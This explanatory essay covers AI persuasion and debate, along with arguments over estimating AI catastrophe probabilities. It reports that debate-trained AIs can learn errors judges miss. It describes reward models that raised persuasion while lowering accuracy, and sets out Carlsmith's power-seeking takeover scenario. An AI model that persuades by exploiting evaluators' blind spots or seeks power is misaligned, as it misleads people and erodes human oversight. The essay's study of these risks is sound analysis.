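Humans have the best chance of staying ahead in delivery. Software can produce a pleasant voice, but a nurse who describes her journey home after a night shift has a standing with the audience that an AI cannot honestly claim. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, even when this is irrational. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues leaves open whether human persuaders would do better in speech or face to face, but it cites reasons to doubt it. Other researchers found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive.

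### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms superintelligence could take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, and need not be faster than they are.

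One argument is that an AI could think much faster than a human debater. Bostrom estimated that computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons. An AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster, but even a much smaller speedup would be a large advantage in a debate. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one, the 15 minutes of preparation in British Parliamentary debating would be like 250 hours. An opponent's seven-minute speech would be like nearly five days, long enough to work through most objections and test several answers to each.

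Wilks granted that superfast stock-trading programs had made fortunes, but thought that a superfast teacher or diplomat would probably not be a great success. Teachers have to wait for their pupils, and one who has misunderstood why a pupil is confused will only think of the wrong explanation sooner. This seems right as an objection to relying on speed alone. But a diplomat who could do several days' thinking between sentences would make fewer blunders, if he was already competent. Speed would therefore help an AI that already argued well much more than one that argued badly.

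A collective superintelligence does best at work that its members can divide, and much of the preparation for a debate can be divided. Some copies of an AI could check figures while others searched for precedents, attacked the draft or played the judge. Human teams do the same on a smaller scale, but they have to explain things to each other and sometimes quarrel. Bostrom expected that digital minds could share memories and that copies could have the same goals. But copies may also share blind spots, and *Superintelligence 5* points out that human groups often benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches.

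Adding more minds may not produce better ideas either. One commenter on the guide observed that there may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers today as in the 18th century, but not 1,000 Mozarts. He blamed the limited attention a field can give to new work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Whichever explanation is right, a thousand copies of an AI would probably help a great deal if the answer to an objection lay in a forgotten transport survey, but much less if it required an idea that none of them was likely to have.

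Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to apply to debate because nobody can give an example of an argument that no human could think of. Such an AI might see that both sides shared a mistaken assumption, or find an explanation so clear that the dispute ended. But a human judge would give no credit for an argument they could not follow, so the AI would lose part of its advantage unless it was also superb at explaining. In a mutual argument with an expert, it could use harder arguments, but only ones the expert could follow.

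Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks found this odd because, he argued, AI had improved through better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, not through faster processors alone. AI's prospects in debate depend largely on whether a fast but mediocre debater could use its extra time to become a good one. It could practise against itself, but it would need some way to tell whether it was improving.

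### Why success at chess and Go may not carry over

AlphaZero could learn without human supervision because the rules of chess and Go determine who has won. It played an enormous number of games against itself and adjusted its play towards whatever had led to wins. A checkmate counted as a win whatever experts thought of the moves, so AlphaZero could discover strategies that no human had taught it and find out at once whether they worked.

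An AI can also debate against itself, but someone has to judge which side won. If judges made only random mistakes, training would be slower but would still favour the better arguments, because the mistakes would average out over many debates. Weaknesses that judges share are a more serious problem. If most judges are too easily impressed by precise figures, for example, an AI that trains on their verdicts will learn to use precise figures whether or not they are relevant, and more training will make it better at this.

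Researchers have tried training AI debaters against each other before a judge, partly because a strong opponent can expose some of the errors that a weak judge would miss. Suppose a debater can answer an objection in two ways. One answer is correct but intricate, and 55 percent of judges accept it. The other is neat but contains an error that most judges miss, and 70 percent accept it. Training on the judges' verdicts would favour the answer with the error. If the opponent points out the error and only 40 percent of judges still accept the neat answer, training would favour the correct one instead. This works only if the opponent finds the error and the judge understands the correction.

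Human verdicts are also slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the opinion of the person reading it. At every turn, an LLM wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two openly available LLMs, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

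The loss of accuracy is small, and it does not show that the LLMs had learned to persuade by lying. In a separate condition, the researchers told an LLM to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. They concluded that the inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of persuasion than its cause. That makes sense, because the reward model scored replies only for their effect on opinion, not for their accuracy. The persuadees could not have provided a check on accuracy either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with how strongly persuadees felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

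This weakens the analogy with chess but doesn't refute it, because some parts of debating do have exact right answers. Software can check whether a quotation is in the source, whether a sum is right, and whether a formal argument is valid. An AI could practise these parts for as long as its developers liked. It would have much more trouble learning how to weigh a small benefit for many bus passengers against a large cost to a few taxpayers, because nobody can give it the correct answer.

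Even without self-play, an AI might surpass individual experts by learning from all of them. An economist who is an excellent debater may know little about law, and a lawyer may struggle to argue about statistics. An LLM that had learned to argue about as well as a good specialist in every field could beat either by moving the debate to a subject they knew less about.

### Limits on how far anyone can persuade

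The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues notes that many people's fixed views and inattention to political arguments have held back lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. The 2025 paper adds that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. It also estimates that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. A shift of that size could decide many elections, but it falls far short of an ability to persuade any person of any claim.

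The conditions were also unusually favourable. In the 2026 experiments on political opinions, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the people being persuaded were paid to take part. Outside a study, many of them would have stopped reading after the first message.

People may also resist persuasion when they notice it. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that people's preference for AI-written adverts fell by 21.2 percentage points when they detected that an AI had written them, though they still preferred them to human-written ones. The AI also lost its usual advantage when the adverts relied on scarcity ("only three left"), which the paper attributes to people being wary of a familiar sales tactic. These findings may not apply to arguments, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

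In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) gives a more theoretical argument for a limit. He was disputing that an AI could rapidly make itself superintelligent by rewriting its own code, but he treats social manipulation as partly a matter of prediction, so his argument applies to persuasion too. An agent that predicts by Bayes' rule can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior probabilities, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. It can also get better data, which requires interacting with the world.

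A judge might sit in silence throughout the debate on buses. If half of all such judges care mainly about cost and half about fairness, and nothing else distinguishes them, then the probability that this judge cares mainly about cost should be put at 50 percent. A superintelligence could not improve on a competent human's estimate, because extra computation cannot replace information the judge has not revealed.

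Benthall himself says his argument is not decisive, and it is weaker for persuasion than it first appears. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so developers can collect far more data about how people respond to arguments than any human debater could. Each reply from the person being persuaded also reveals something about them. A silent judge gives a system the least to go on, but a face, an accent or a choice of newspaper may still be informative if the system has seen enough examples.

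A ceiling on persuasion would also apply to human debaters. If no one can move an audience by more than 16 points, an AI that moves it by 15 will still beat an expert who moves it by 8. This ceiling would rule out an AI that could talk anyone into anything, but an AI could still surpass experts as long as they are some way below the ceiling.

### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

The best-known forecast is a post by Altman from 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and thought this might "lead to some very strange outcomes". He gave no year and did not define "superhuman", which might mean more persuasive than the average person, than the best human, or than any human could be. An AI could meet the first standard years before the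 second.

By October 2025, he was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that deliberately seizes power, according to the show notes for Conversations with Tyler. An AI could persuade people this way without winning an argument, for instance by gently agreeing with the same opinion in millions of conversations.

In July 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues wrote that if the amount of information in a conversation is a key driver of persuasion, AI could become more persuasive than even elite humans, because it can produce so much information almost instantly. They did not expect larger models to be the main cause. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computation would add 1.59 points to its persuasive effect, and a hundred times as much would add 3.19. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size but had received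 different later training already differed by 3.5 points.

Kobi Hackenburg, lead author on both papers, set a clearer standard in the abstract of a Cambridge talk on 2 March 2026, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* The abstract announced experiments that pitted AI against increasingly elite human persuaders, ending with world championship debaters (Hackenburg, 2026). By that standard, AI persuasion was superhuman by June, when he and his colleagues reported that AI had a larger persuasive effect than the debaters in text conversations. However, "out-argue" overstates this result, because in the conversations that counted toward it, the AI and the debaters each talked separately to members of the public rather than to each other.

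## Whether AI risk should be argued in probabilities

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think anyone arguing about it should give its probability. Deutsch's followers generally reply that nobody could know such a number. The two camps disagree about what good reasoning is, so they could hear the same argument, from a human or an AI, and reach opposite verdicts.

### What P(doom) means

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Much of the habit of stating it comes from LessWrong, where the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky taught many readers to treat Bayes' rule as the standard for all reasoning. The habit also comes partly from philosophers who compare dangers to decide which deserve the most effort. One of them, Toby Ord, estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that there is a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe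 in the next hundred years, and a one in ten chance of one from AI.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defends using probabilities to argue about AI risk. He thinks rough numbers communicate a view better than phrases like "significant risk" and make it easier for other people to disagree with it. Two people can both call a risk significant when one means 1 percent and the other means 40 percent.

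Two figures for P(doom) are comparable only if they measure the same risk under the same assumptions, and often they don't. Carlsmith's covers catastrophes that happen by 2070 because AI systems seek power, which leaves out a dictator who misuses an obedient AI. Liron Shapira, a software engineer and podcaster, gives 50 percent in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. When Shapira asked Max Tegmark for his figure during a debate on banning superintelligence, Tegmark first specified that he was assuming AI would continue to have no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States. Someone who says 20 percent if nobody regulates AI may agree completely with someone who says 5 percent because they expect strict regulation.

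### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split the argument that AI systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

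| Premise | Probability if the premises above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
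| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe he means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have.

The figures can be multiplied because each one is the probability of a premise given that the earlier premises are true. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. So the 40 percent for disempowerment is his credence that AI would disempower humanity if it had already caused a trillion dollars of damage (about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas), not his overall credence in disempowerment.

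Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 percent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. A change to one premise could account for most of that increase. Doubling the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems, for example, would have doubled the total.

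The product of six probabilities can be modest even when each is high. If Carlsmith had given each premise 90 percent, the product would have been 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53 percent, so someone who found every premise very likely would be close to undecided about the conclusion. To reach 90 percent overall, he would have needed to give each premise more than 98 percent.

When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. His calculation is therefore a much better reason to take the danger seriously than to accept the figure of 5 percent.

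The breakdown is probably more useful than the total because it helps two people find where they disagree. For example, Carlsmith doubts that very intelligent systems would converge on morally right goals just because those goals were right. A reader who found such convergence plausible might think that losing power to these systems would not be so bad, and lower the 95 percent for catastrophe to 30, which would bring the total below 2 percent. That reader and Carlsmith could then argue about moral convergence instead of the other five premises.

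Debaters who compared probabilities would have to make sure that they meant the same thing by each premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's. It pairs his requirement that systems understand power with its own claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. A system could meet either requirement without meeting the other, so the two may have different probabilities.

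### Arguments with many steps

Some critics think that splitting a claim into many steps tends to produce a low overall probability whatever the subject. Yudkowsky has called this the Multiple Stage Fallacy.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can go wrong if one forgets how much the earlier premises, if true, should change one's view of the later ones. Suppose a student has a 60 percent chance of passing any one of six exams. Multiplying the six chances together gives about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. But a student who has passed the first few is probably a good student. If the chance rises to 80 percent for the second exam, 90 percent for the third and 95 percent for each of the last three, the chance of passing all six is about 37 percent.

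People may also be reluctant to call anything 98 percent likely, so every extra premise lowers the product of the probabilities for no good reason. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith grants this, noting that scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity without a strong incentive, and he accepts that his product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

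He replies that a shorter argument may only hide the steps. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover in one go may forget that people have to build the system, deploy it and then fail to stop it. As a check, he recast the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also estimated the chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe, and got about 95 percent. Both checks are weak, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

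Splitting an argument into steps can also make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if developers notice the danger, find a remedy, make it work, persuade their rivals to adopt it and keep it working for decades. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of survival is only 33 percent. Either argument depends on all its steps being necessary, so a critic who can describe another route to the same outcome has a much better objection than one who only counts the steps.

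### Shapira's case for credences

In late 2024, Shapira debated the use of such numbers with Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast Increments. Chugg was doing a doctorate in statistics and machine learning, and Masrani had done his in a laboratory that used Bayesian methods. Both accept Bayesian statistics, which applies Bayes' rule to data, but reject Bayesian reasoning as a general account of knowledge.

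Shapira began by asking Chugg and Masrani for their P(doom). Chugg said any number he gave would be a gut feeling that changed wildly from day to day. Masrani also gave no number, but said he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. Shapira then asked them to think of humanity's next hundred years as a bridge and say whether it looked solid or rickety. Masrani thought it would hold, though he agreed he would not have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis.

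This exchange illustrates the claim that people who refuse to give a probability often have a rough one in mind. By comparing AI doom to the Rapture, Masrani conveyed that he thinks it extremely unlikely. Shapira suggested that a phrase like "too close for comfort" might correspond to a probability between 1 and 20 percent. People also have to act even if they decline to estimate. A town that refuses to guess whether its dam will fail, and so spends nothing on repairs, is acting as though the risk were small.

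Shapira used bets to give credences a more definite meaning. He offered his opponents a hypothetical bet on the coming American presidential election, in which they could choose either candidate and risk $10 to win $1,000. The bet breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000), or about 1 percent. Chugg said he would take it, and agreed that he would eventually refuse if the $1,000 prize kept shrinking. The prize at which he began to refuse would roughly reveal his credence, provided he neither enjoyed gambling nor feared losing $10.

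Bayesians often add that credences must obey the rules of probability or they will lead to bad bets. Someone who is 60 percent sure that it will rain and 60 percent sure that it won't should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if it rains, and $60 for one that returns $100 if it doesn't. Buying both means paying $120 for a certain $100. A critic can avoid this loss by refusing to bet, but would find it harder to avoid every choice that depends on the weather.

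Shapira's ideal of reasoning is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, with shorter programs starting at higher weights, and updates the weights as new observations arrive. No computer could run it in full. Shapira compares it to a chess program that examines every possible continuation, which would play perfectly but take longer than the lifetime of the universe. He thinks people reason well to the extent that they approximate it, even if they never do the arithmetic.

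Chugg objected that the approximation leaves out the hard part, because people never start with a complete list of hypotheses, and a new idea forces them to reassign the probabilities of all the old ones. When Shapira asked where critical rationalists get their own hypotheses, Masrani said he did not know, and that answering would amount to solving artificial general intelligence. Neither side, then, has a practical account of how people come up with ideas.

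### The critical rationalist case

Popper's objection to assigning probabilities to theories is more fundamental than doubts about AI forecasts. In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) describe his view that observations can refute a general theory but never make it more probable. On this view, seeing another white swan does not make it more probable that all swans are white, though a single black swan would refute the claim.

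They support this with an argument from the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically equivalent to "all non-white things are not swans". If a white swan made the claim more probable, so would a red pen, which is neither white nor a swan, and that seems absurd.

A Bayesian can accept that the pen is evidence that all swans are white and still explain why nobody collects pens to test the claim. Suppose that, if some swans are not white, one in a billion non-white things is a swan. Someone picks a non-white thing at random and finds that it is not a swan. That result was certain if all swans are white and almost certain if some are not, so by Bayes' rule a credence of 50 percent in the claim rises by less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The example shows that evidence can be nearly worthless, which is a much weaker conclusion than Popper's.

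Masrani's preferred argument is that scientists want bold theories with a great deal of content, so they must want improbable ones, and a method that aims for high probability is aiming in the wrong direction. Content is Popper's term for everything that follows from a statement. "It will rain on Monday and flood the cricket pitch" has more content than "it will rain on Monday", but it is less probable because both things have to happen. A statement that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't", is certain but gives no information about the weather.

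This objection does not apply to Bayesians, who aim to give each claim the credence that the evidence supports, not to believe only probable things. A bold theory may start with a low probability and become much more probable when a risky prediction comes true. Someone deciding whether to move the pitch's lawnmower to higher ground also needs to know whether a flood is likely, even if the answer is dull.

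Masrani and Chugg were most concerned about people comparing numbers that have very different origins. Geologists can estimate the chance of an enormous eruption from the record of past ones, and astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. Nobody can do either for superintelligence. Masrani thinks Ord makes a guess look like a measurement by listing a figure for AI alongside figures for volcanoes and asteroids. Masrani is happy to rate the strength of his beliefs from one to ten, as long as nobody calls the rating a probability.

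This complaint has some force, because a single number doesn't show how well evidence supports it. A gambler may put the chance of rolling a six at one in six, and a stranger may give the same chance that a shop has closed down. One phone call could change the stranger's estimate completely, while a few dozen rolls should hardly affect the gambler's. But forecasters could report how much an estimate might change, as Carlsmith did, instead of abandoning it.

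Chugg also argued that only the reasons behind an estimate matter. If one analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and another at one in fifty, they will ask each other why, discuss alliances, weapons and incentives, and perhaps change each other's minds. He saw nothing to gain by attaching a new number afterwards. But someone choosing between a cheap shelter and an expensive one may be unable to use "we discussed it and I am less worried now", so the number has some use even if the reasons came first.

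### A coin that nobody may toss again

In one example from the debate, a drunk man at a party tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads and three tails, in no obvious pattern. He claims that the coin always produces this exact sequence. Shapira asked how a critical rationalist would choose between this hypothesis and the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

Masrani said he would ask the man to toss it again. Shapira ruled that out and asked for his best guess now. After some resistance, Chugg said the claim was very implausible because he couldn't think of a mechanism that would make a coin do this. Shapira gave similar reasons, and put the chance of a fair coin at about 97 percent and the chance of a magic trick at about 3 percent. Chugg replied that both sides had given the same reasons and only Shapira had added a number.

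Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences. Suppose a trick coin always repeats one sequence, and each sequence was equally likely to be the one. Before the first run, a fair coin and a trick coin each had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the sequence that appeared, so the run should leave the credence in a trick at 3 percent. If the next ten tosses repeat the sequence, that credence rises to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 ÷ 1,024), or about 97 percent. If they don't repeat it, the man's claim is false.

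A second run would nearly settle the question for anyone, so the choice of philosophy makes little practical difference here. It matters much more when nobody can run the test. People can test parts of the argument about AI risk, for instance by checking whether AI systems seek power in experiments, but they cannot test whether humanity survives superintelligence before deciding whether to build it.

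### Predicting the growth of knowledge

Critical rationalists have a separate reason to distrust long-range forecasts. What happens over the next fifty years will depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery. The danger from AI depends on future knowledge of how to build and control very capable systems, so on this view nobody can assign a meaningful probability to the outcome.

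The argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but less so about whether they will happen. A doctor cannot describe a drug that nobody has invented, but might reasonably think a new treatment for asthma is more likely within twenty years than a cure for ageing. Still, such forecasts should become less reliable the more they depend on new ideas, and forecasts about superintelligence depend on them heavily.

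Shapira answered by citing the record of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. A market is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the events it prices at 70 percent happen. Shapira said the figure on the market Manifold was about 68 percent, even though many of its questions concern politics and other subjects with no ready statistics on past cases.

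Masrani accepted that markets can be calibrated on questions about the next year or so. He thought accuracy declines after that, and cited the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's warning against forecasts beyond ten years. He also pointed out that calibration is easy on easy questions, such as whether there will be flights next Christmas.

Shapira thought the admission about one year conceded almost the whole argument. It does seem to defeat the claim that a probability is meaningless without a table of past cases, but it lends much less support to a P(doom) that covers decades. There have not been hundreds of superintelligences, so nobody can count how often forecasts of 10 percent came true.

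Markets cannot fill this gap, because someone who correctly bets on human extinction has no way to collect. Masrani asked whether Shapira stopped trusting markets when their estimates differed from his. Shapira said the payout problem was a known flaw in one sort of bet, and that his own P(doom) came from Bayesian reasoning, not from a market. His explanation is reasonable, but it means he cannot use the markets' record to support his own estimate. He had also said that no single Manifold user was as consistently well calibrated as the market as a whole.

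### Whether the estimates should guide policy

People can also accept that P(doom) is meaningful but deny that governments should use it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor made this practical objection in a 2024 blog post, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable To Inform Policy*. In Shapira's summary, Kapoor thinks probabilities work well in statistics, but people should not use them for future events without a good set of past cases.

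An official can check an estimate of flood risk against a century of river levels, but there is no comparable record for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Experts who estimate that chance may disagree by a factor of ten or more. If a government restricts an industry based on one expert's estimate, the people harmed by the restriction can fairly ask why it chose that expert.

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, Shapira (2024) dismissed the post as a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. He gave a better answer in the debate with Chugg and Masrani. He could not say whether the chance of a nuclear war in the next century was 1, 5 or 90 percent. But he was confident that it was more than ten times the chance of a large asteroid impact, so a very imprecise estimate can still be good enough to rank two dangers.

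Whether a rough estimate is good enough for policy depends on the policy. Suppose engineers put a dam's chance of failing in the next ten years between 1 and 40 percent. The town should pay for an inspection even if the chance is only 1 percent, but it should probably not relocate every household unless the true figure is near the top of the range. Similarly, a government could use estimates as rough as Carlsmith's to justify testing AI systems or requiring companies to report accidents, but a permanent ban would need a stronger case. If the range ran from one in a million to 40 percent, it would be little help even in deciding on cheap measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right.

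The objection that nobody can forecast an AI catastrophe applies to reassuring estimates as well. An official who ignores a P(doom) of 20 percent for that reason has no better grounds for relying on one of 0.1 percent.

### Häggström's "vulgopopperianism"

Häggström made a related complaint about people who demand proof from only one side. In a February 2017 blog post, he coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who knows a little of Popper and likes the asymmetry in the swan example, where one black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Given two competing hypotheses, a vulgopopperian finds some asymmetry that puts nearly all the burden of proof on the one they dislike, and assumes the other is true until the disliked one is proved.

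Häggström was arguing against two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had criticised his book and Bostrom's at a seminar. The question was whether human technology could achieve superintelligence by 2100. According to Häggström, they treated "no" as the default, like "all swans are white", and dismissed the evidence for "yes" as showing a "mere logical possibility", so that only an actual superintelligence would refute them.

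Häggström then imagined an opponent with the opposite bias. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a specific obstacle, perhaps a theorem showing that only a hopelessly long search could find a working design, and that everyone should assume superintelligence is achievable until someone identifies that obstacle. Häggström thought this position exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues'.

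In a later exchange on Facebook, Dubhashi said that he also ignored the non-zero chance that a black hole at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, would destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that this chance was tiny. Nobody had done the same for AI, he said, and his critics had only a hunch. His point was that people need a reason to call a risk negligible, just as they do to call it large.

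The charge works well against anyone who moves from "you have not proved that AI is dangerous" to "AI is safe". However, we can treat two hypotheses symmetrically without giving each a probability of 50 percent. A detailed story about the future deserves a lower starting probability than a vague one because it has more ways to be wrong. Carlsmith worried that his own scenario was "a very specific way things could go". It is therefore not arbitrary to demand more evidence that a long chain of events will happen than that it will fail somewhere.

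The charge also doesn't fit all critical rationalists equally well. Chugg refused to put a number on the risk of nuclear war, but he was worried about it and wanted to discuss the reasons. Masrani, who rejected probabilities and then classed AI doom with the Rapture, came closer to what Häggström had in mind. But Masrani also asked Shapira to take him through the argument from the beginning, and said it might change his mind.

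### Disagreements about probability and disagreements about AI

Shapira, Chugg and Masrani agreed more about probability than their tone suggested. For the debate, all three treated the world as deterministic, so that a probability describes what someone knows and not a property of the event. They also all accepted statistics and thought that people believe some things more strongly than others.

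They disagreed about whether strength of belief obeys the rules of probability. Bayesians often appeal to Cox's theorem, which shows that if a single number can represent how plausible a claim is, and these numbers meet certain consistency conditions, they must behave like probabilities. Masrani does not dispute the proof, but he rejects the assumption that beliefs come with such numbers and says that nobody has to make it.

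Agreeing on whether to use probabilities would not settle the argument about AI risk. Carlsmith and Shapira both state credences, but Carlsmith began at 5 percent and Shapira gives 50. If Masrani stated one, it would presumably be close to zero, because he considers the fear of superintelligence science fiction and worries more about autonomous weapons and face recognition. A critical rationalist could also refuse to give a number and still conclude that the best available explanation of how AI systems acquire goals implies great danger. Chugg and Masrani reach a different conclusion partly because they share Deutsch's view that current methods do not lead to human-like creativity.

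The two disputes overlap on the question of how capable an AI reasoner could become. Shapira treats the accuracy of prediction markets as a lower bound on what a single well-built AI could achieve. Such an AI could run many copies of itself, pool what they know, and act on better probabilities than any human's. For a Bayesian, that would be most of what it takes to outreason people. A critical rationalist would want to know whether the AI could also explain its forecasts and think of a possibility that was not already on its list.

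## Full-length debates against trained human debaters

AI systems have debated trained humans since 2018. IBM built the first of these systems from many separate programs, and later researchers used LLMs. Most of these contests lacked a feature of debating tournaments, such as live speech, opponents who can respond, or experienced adjudicators. A human won the best-known match, and in an experiment published in 2026 an LLM and its human opponents finished almost level.

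### How Project Debater built a speech

IBM started work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to have it debate a champion on stage. In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) explain that they divided the task among four modules because they thought it implausible that a single AI model could hold a debate.

The first module searched for arguments. Before any debate, it split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed each sentence by its words and by the people, places and topics it mentioned. Once it had a motion, it used this index to find sentences that might contain a relevant claim or piece of evidence, and neural networks ranked them by how likely they were to be relevant arguments. It could also search for arguments on related topics, such as multi-party systems when the motion was about the two-party system in the United States.

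The module then sorted the arguments by stance. The format assigned Project Debater the government side, which supports the motion, but the system had to work out whether each sentence helped that side or the opposition. This can be difficult. For example, "Pupils who missed preschool had caught up by the age of ten" counts against subsidising preschools without mentioning public money. Misjudging the stance was one of the system's most common errors, and could make it present its opponent's arguments as its own. The system kept the opposing arguments it found because its opponent might use them.

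The second module stored general arguments that apply to many motions. If a motion proposes a ban, for example, a debater can argue that the ban would create a black market. People wrote these arguments or edited ones that software had extracted, and they added quotations, analogies and ways to introduce a topic. A classifier picked the groups of texts that suited the motion.

The third module prepared rebuttals. It first listed claims that the opponent might make, taken from the first two modules and, for a few motions, from an online debating guide called iDebate. Speech-recognition software transcribed the opponent's speech, and other programs checked which of the listed claims appeared in it. The module then chose a reply to each of those claims, such as opposing evidence from newspapers. Certain words, such as "harmful", could also trigger a ready-made response. Project Debater could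 therefore rebut an argument only if it had listed the claim in advance or recognised one of these words, whereas a human debater can answer an argument they have never heard before.

The fourth module used fixed rules to assemble the speech. It removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by meaning and gave each group a theme, such as poverty. It then chose a varied set of good arguments, smoothed the wording and fitted the paragraphs into a template, and a speech synthesizer read the speech aloud. Project Debater mostly selected and arranged arguments that people had already made. In tests on 78 motions, about 42 percent of the content came from newspaper articles, 27 percent from the store of general arguments, 18 percent from stock phrases and the rest from rebuttals.

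### The match against Harish Natarajan

The system debuted publicly on 11 February 2019 at an IBM conference in San Francisco. Its opponent, Harish Natarajan, had won the European championships in 2012 and reached the final of the world championships in 2016. The motion called for preschool subsidies. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two four-minute speeches and a two-minute closing statement. According to Government Technology, IBM chose the topic, and the system had no internet connection. Slonim and his colleagues say they had never used the motion to develop the system.

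Natarajan argued that the money could do more good elsewhere (Synced, 2019). The audience voted before and after the debate, and he won because support for the motion fell from 79 to 62 percent while opposition rose from 13 to 30 percent. But when the organisers asked the audience which side had enriched their knowledge more, 58 percent said Project Debater and 20 percent said Natarajan.

These results are compatible because someone can learn a lot about the benefits of preschool and still conclude that a government should spend the money on something else. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim said that the system scored significantly higher than its human opponents on the knowledge question in almost all of its debates. But Natarajan seems to have been better than the system at showing what the information meant for the motion.

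The vote also put Project Debater at a disadvantage. As Slonim and colleagues point out, it could win over only the 21 percent who did not already support the motion, while Natarajan could win over 87 percent. Random switching also hurts the larger side more. If one person in ten on each side had switched at random, the motion would have lost about eight points and gained about one. That would account for less than half of the 17-point fall, so Natarajan probably did persuade many people.

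Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* puts the audience at about 800, of whom 416 voted both times. They all heard the same two speakers debate the same motion once, so the result is weak evidence about how often such a machine would win. Natarajan might have done worse on another topic, and the machine might have done better if they had swapped sides. The audience was also an unusual group, which Fortune (2019) describes as journalists, technology insiders and software engineers. The match did show that a machine could keep up a live exchange with one of the world's best debaters for 20 minutes.

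Project Debater's earlier matches add little evidence. In June 2018, it faced the Israeli national champion, Noa Ovadia, and then debated telemedicine with another Israeli debater, Dan Zafrir, according to DSIAC's *IBM AI Learns the Art of Debate*. It won one of these debates and nearly tied the other, in front of smaller audiences. A win, a near tie and a later loss against three different people are consistent with a wide range of abilities.

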